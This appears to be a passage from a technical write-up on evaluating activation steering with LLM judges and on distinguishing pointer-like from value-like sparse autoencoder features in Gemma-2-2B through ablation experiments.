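Judges make strange errors even with clear instructions. *Steering LLMs?* includes a drawing of a house made almost entirely of the word "hypertrophy", produced by a feature labelled "training". The judge gave it 0 for the concept, although its instructions were to disregard grammar and coherence. It also gave 0 for the label "ornithology" to a biography in which Walt Disney was a bird that grew up among finches and sparrows. A keyword count would have detected the concept in both. In contrast, the judge gave full marks for the concept of alcohol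 to an answer that correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added an irrelevant warning about drinking too much. AxBench-style scores measure whether a concept is present, which is a weaker requirement than the text being about it.

People disagree about such scores as well. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), five people in the original AxBench study each scored 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge was thus about as good as another person, but a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to only a third of the variance. A single score therefore means little, though averages over many texts can still be informative.

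How often people agree with the judge also depends on the question. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), human annotators accepted the judge's decision on topic for 97% of 100 texts and its fluency score for 73%. They could see the judge's score when marking whether they agreed, which probably raised both figures. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had its own authors score 1,200 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with the judge was adequate for the concept and for fluency but weaker for following the instruction, mostly because the judge gave a 2 to 176 texts that they had given a 1.

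*AutoLexSteer* compared its judge with three graduate students who scored 200 texts. With scores reduced to success or failure, the judge matched the students' majority on 87% of the texts. It did worst on abstract words such as "belief" and "ambiguity", where the students also disagreed most, partly over whether a paraphrase counted as the target. Unlike medicine, which is fairly concrete, "professional prose" is abstract, so a judge scoring it would need a separate check against human scores.

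The judge can be less independent than it looks. *MetaSteer* (2026) raises the concern that steering studies often use the same model to generate text and to grade it. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and also graded the answers, which may have favoured methods that learned to imitate its style. *MetaSteer* found moderately strong agreement (about 0.70) between a judge and a person, but tested only 50 texts with one annotator.

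The judge in *AutoLexSteer* may also be biased toward finding the target in the steered continuation, because labels reveal which of the two continuations is steered. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order would be an easy fix.

Small details of the prompt also matter, because steered texts usually stop at a fixed length, often mid-sentence. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrote the AxBench prompts to tell the judge that such an ending is not a fluency defect. That instruction is necessary for texts of exactly 100 tokens, as in the medicine example.

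### Features that serve a function

When we use probes, word lists or judges with a subject label, we assume that the feature has a subject, but many features may not. For instance, a feature in a version of Gemma-2-9B is active on every token that follows a punctuation mark. Others may help the model repeat a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is.

Hoang and colleagues (July 2026) use an analogy with programming to distinguish the two kinds of feature. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a city's association with France, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. They studied both kinds in three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

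To find pointer-like features, they used four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule. In one, the model sees a random sequence of words, and when the sequence appears again it must write the word that followed the first time. Another uses invented facts such as "every storpist is a stopin". The third assigns labels to sets of trigger words. The fourth is translation, which also requires some knowledge of vocabulary. A feature qualified if it was active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples, and also in at least 90% of the questions within at least 90% of the prompt families. Between 4 and 78 features qualified for each combination of task and SAE. For value-like features, they selected those needed to change the country that the model associates with a city.

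Ablating the pointer-like features together lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations, always by more than ablating the same number of other features with similar activity. In one SAE, removing nine features reduced accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing a control group left it at 93.6% on average. The groups therefore matter for the tasks, although some features in them may not.

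Hoang and colleagues then ablated each feature separately in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Scaling each change to length one gives a direction v_i, and the average agreement among n contexts is

C = Σ (v_i · v_k) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ k

C is 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect on the output, and near zero if the effects are unrelated. Further tests checked for more complicated patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

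Of 239 pointer-like cases (some features recur across tasks), only three had effects along a single direction and three had effects within a few dimensions. Another 74 were diffuse, and the remaining 159 fitted none of these patterns. Effects confined to one or a few dimensions should be rare among copying features, because copying "apple" and copying "car" raise different logits.

Value-like features had more consistent effects, but less consistent than their name suggests. Of the 10,632 with enough contexts, only 25 had effects along a single direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects within a few dimensions. Removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. Researchers should therefore report how much a feature's effect varies between prompts as well as the average, even when the feature has a clear subject.

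These results come from one layer of one small model, and the categories depend on chosen thresholds. No feature appeared in both the value-like and pointer-like groups, but the two selection methods differed too much for this to establish a clean division across the whole SAE. The ablation results are firmer evidence that a feature can strongly affect what the model writes without favouring any particular words.

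Both main measures can easily give misleading results for such a feature. Suppose a copying feature is active on medical prompts that mention a drug several times. Ablating it stops the model from repeating the drug's name, so the medical word count falls, the medical probe score probably falls too, and the feature looks like a medicine feature. On prompts about tenancy law, the same ablation would remove "tenant" and lower the legal scores. On neutral prompts with nothing to repeat, neither measure would change. The researcher can identify the function by running the ablation on prompts about several subjects and checking whether the affected words change with the subject.

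The keyword count adapts to this purpose more easily than the concept-domain probe, because its list can change with each prompt. The accuracy that Hoang and colleagues measured is in effect a keyword count whose list has one word, the correct answer to that prompt. A concept-domain probe has one fixed direction and a subject built into its training labels, so it can't track an answer that changes with each prompt. A probe trained to distinguish prompts that require copying from similar prompts that don't might detect the copying operation inside the model, but the count would still be needed to check whether the model copied the right word.
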